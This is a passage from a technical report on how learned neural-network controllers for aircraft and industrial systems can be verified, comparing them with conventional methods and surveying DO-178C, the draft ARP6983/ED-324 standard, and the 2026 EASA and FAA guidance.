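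Most of the program around the network is ordinary code, so conventional methods work on it as well as ever. Static analysis, for instance, is well suited to finding unchecked values like the one that caused the "not a number" failures in NASA's research model. The network's timing can be easier to verify than that of conventional software, because a plain network performs the same number of multiplications for every input, while hand-written code with many branches may take much longer in rare cases.

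Engineers can also verify that the flight software computes the same function as the trained network. They can compare outputs on many inputs, or bound the rounding errors mathematically. Without this check, test results from the trained network might not apply to the software in the aircraft, though the check doesn't show that the network itself is good.

Developers can also use run-time safety monitors with a learning agent, as they do on aircraft with conventional controllers. With run-time assurance, developers can trace the switching program's requirements, test its decisions to full MC/DC and calculate stability margins for the fallback controller.

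### Conventional controllers also rest on models and finite tests

Conventional verification mainly shows that the software meets its requirements, which doesn't prove that the aircraft is safe. Suppose an aircraft can safely use its thrust reversers only when both main wheels carry weight. The decision "lever and (left or right)" would still pass all four tests, and reviewers could trace it to a requirement, even though that requirement was wrong.

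Stability margins depend on a model of the plant. In one of NASA's F-15 flight tests, the aerodynamic model gave an incorrect prediction of the aircraft's stability, and that error would also have affected calculations for a hand-written controller. Engineers use margins because they expect such errors, but they have to judge how large the errors might be.

Tests of conventional software are also finite. Butler and Finelli were writing about ordinary life-critical software when they argued that testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. DO-178C doesn't require a measured failure rate. Level A requires more evidence than level C, but no calculation converts that evidence into a probability of failure.

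The main advantage of readable code is that engineers can reason about the cases between their tests. For the "on below 20" thermostat, tests at 19.9 and 20.1 degrees are strong evidence about every other temperature, because anyone can see that the program makes one comparison. The network that leaves the heater off between 18.40 and 18.41 degrees passed 451 tests, but nobody could have justified extending those results to other temperatures by reading its weights. This advantage shrinks as conventional software gets more complicated.

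The table compares the main methods. "Cost of a change" means the work needed to renew the evidence after the controller changes.

| Method | Object checked | Evidence | Scope | Cost of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing and review | Requirements, design, code | Recorded links and people's judgement | Whatever reviewers can understand | Review of the linked parts |
| MC/DC | Decisions in the code | Tests derived from requirements | The logic, but not the numbers in it | Affected tests |
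| Linear margins | Linear model of the loop | Calculation | Small deviations at each operating point | New calculation at each affected point |
| Static analysis | Code | Automatic proof | All inputs, but only certain errors | Another automatic analysis |
| Model checking | Model of the mode logic | Exhaustive exploration | Every state of the model | Another exploration |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Flight computer with simulated plant | Finite number of runs | Situations that engineers tried | Repeated runs in real time |
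| Invariant testing | Simulated closed loop | Finite number of runs and a monitor | Situations tried, or a failure rate for random ones | The whole suite after any retraining |
| Proof for a fixed network | Network and plant equations | Mathematical proof | Every run that meets the assumptions | A new proof, unless the old one allows the update |

Invariant testing of a trained network takes as long after a small update as after a large one, and with a slow simulator the suite can take hours. A developer who corrects one threshold in conventional control software may need to run only a few tests. However, developers don't have to rewrite the invariants after retraining, as long as the task and the plant stay the same.

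### Learned and traditional controllers under the same formulas

To find out whether learned controllers behave better or worse than conventional ones, researchers have to test both on the same plants with the same requirements. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) did this in *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* for nine systems from seven industrial domains. Each system came as a Simulink model with a traditional controller built in.

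| System | Task | Traditional controller | Blocks in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | Model predictive control | 297 |
| Lane keeping | Stay in the centre of a lane | Model predictive control | 427 |
| Parking | Park on a target spot | Model predictive control | 224 |
| Chemical reactor | Move the reactor to a new conversion rate | Model predictive control | 316 |
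| Rocket | Land on a target position | Model predictive control | 175 |
| Fuel control | Maintain the air-fuel ratio | PI and feedforward | 281 |
| Wind turbine | Keep key components at the demanded values | PID and lookup table | 161 |
| Steam condenser | Maintain the pressure | PID | 56 |
| Water tank | Maintain the water level | PID | 919 |

A PID controller adds three corrections, based on the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A PI controller leaves out the third. In the cruise control, a model predictive controller uses a linear model to predict how both cars will move over a short period, then picks the acceleration with the best predicted result. Five of the nine traditional controllers use model predictive control. They have no hand-written rule for each situation either, although engineers can read the model and the goal.

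Song and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train a network to replace each traditional controller. They rewarded the cruise control network for driving close to the set speed and penalized it for violating the safe distance. For each system, they tried several learning algorithms, configurations and reward functions and kept the best network. They then compared the learned and traditional controllers and searched for runs in which either kind violated its STL formulas.

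The learned controllers didn't always outperform the traditional ones. In several cases they had trouble controlling more than one output or balancing several requirements, even though Song and colleagues had selected the best of many networks. The traditional controllers were published examples, many from Simulink's toolboxes, so a manufacturer's carefully tuned controller might have done better.

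The study also found that the search programs of the time were not effective enough for learned controllers. Such a result is hard to interpret without an independent way to find violations, since a search may find nothing either because it failed or because the controller is good.

Song and colleagues also built three types of hybrid that switched between the traditional controller and the network. The type that chose between them according to the situation did best in most cases. This resembles run-time assurance, but the aim was to improve performance, and better average performance doesn't prove that the switching is safe.

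Later work has changed the finding about search programs more than the other findings. In the 2025 and 2026 falsification competitions, FReaK and GLLMPro reliably found violations for neural controllers on which some other programs failed completely, so the choice of program still matters a great deal.

The 2026 results also show that violations aren't always harder to find in a learned controller. Random sampling quickly found violations for the magnet's neural controller under the tighter tolerance, but none for the gearbox's speed requirement. Because the plants and requirements differ, these results don't establish which kind of controller is safer. That comparison requires paired controllers like those of Song and colleagues.

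### DO-178C and software that adapts in flight

DO-178C fits even less well when a controller's weights keep changing in flight. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined this problem for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*. NASA's Langley Research Center first surveyed adaptive methods and their safety problems. Honeywell then assessed how one example of an adaptive controller affected each DO-178C objective.

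Wilkinson and colleagues start from the premise that all safety assurance in aviation assumes people can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. A system that learns as it runs may break this assumption. They found it extremely difficult to determine how the current process applies to adaptive systems in general, but possible for a specific one. They also identified further objectives for the aircraft system as a whole, and advised engineers to consider adaptation from that level onwards instead of leaving it to the software team.

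A learning controller like the one on NASA's F-15 would have the most trouble meeting DO-178C's two objectives for data files that influence a program's behaviour. The file has to be correct and complete, and developers have to verify it. The controller's weights are data of this kind, but the F-15's networks updated them every 0.0125 seconds, so after one minute the aircraft was using the 4,800th version. Nobody can verify that version before the flight, which means these two objectives can't be met as written for the weights in use. The objectives for source code are less of a problem because the code stays the same while the controller learns. Developers can trace the learning rule to a requirement and test it to full coverage.

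Developers could instead classify the weights as ordinary variables, like the accumulated error in a PID controller. The objectives for data files would no longer apply, but software tests would have to cover the values the weights can take. The F-15's networks had 23 weights. Testing only the highest and lowest value of each, in every combination, would take about 8.4 million tests per flight condition. A proof that covers a range of policies, such as the earlier update budget, would be more practical.

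DO-178C also says that software requirements must be verifiable. "Adapt to damage" is not verifiable until somebody specifies the damage, the time allowed and the behaviour that counts as recovery. NASA's team could not have written a verifiable requirement for unwanted roll, because they had no agreed limit for it.

### Certification guidance in October 2026

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. An earlier version of EUROCAE's working group page gave a target of the end of 2025. In August 2025, after a first ballot at SAE had produced about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

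The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 prohibits learning in operation. The first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment. Once in service, a model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Developers could presumably retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, but the aircraft could not update it in flight.

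The draft also excludes functions above level C, whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A learning flight controller like the F-15's would be outside its scope for both reasons. A network that imitates an expert and stays fixed might qualify in a less critical function, because imitation is a form of supervised learning. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the document.

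The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing regulations in parallel. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly to align aviation with the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a framework for systems that assist people or work with them, including systems that use supervised or unsupervised learning. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had still not responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

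EASA's technical guidance has moved further than its regulations. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI in June, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. However, developers can train a policy by reinforcement learning and freeze it before approval. EASA's announcement doesn't mention controllers that continue to learn in service, so the new scope doesn't imply permission to use them.

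mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the paper's opening chapters, describes an idea that would bring certification closer to invariant testing. Developers would define precisely the conditions that the AI has to handle, and this definition would stand in for the missing links between requirements and weights. If that description is accurate, the definition would do much the same work as the assumptions in a guarantee, and testers would have to justify it just as carefully.

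The FAA is also still developing guidance, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so it does not set objectives for applicants to meet for either kind.

The main reason for this work has been applications other than learned flight controllers. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists applications such as spotting other aircraft, detecting debris on runways, inspecting aircraft for maintenance and managing traffic flow. Many use computer vision, and none directly controls an aircraft's surfaces or engines. A large set of labelled pictures can serve as the main test for an image classifier, but a controller needs closed-loop tests whatever the final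 guidance requires.
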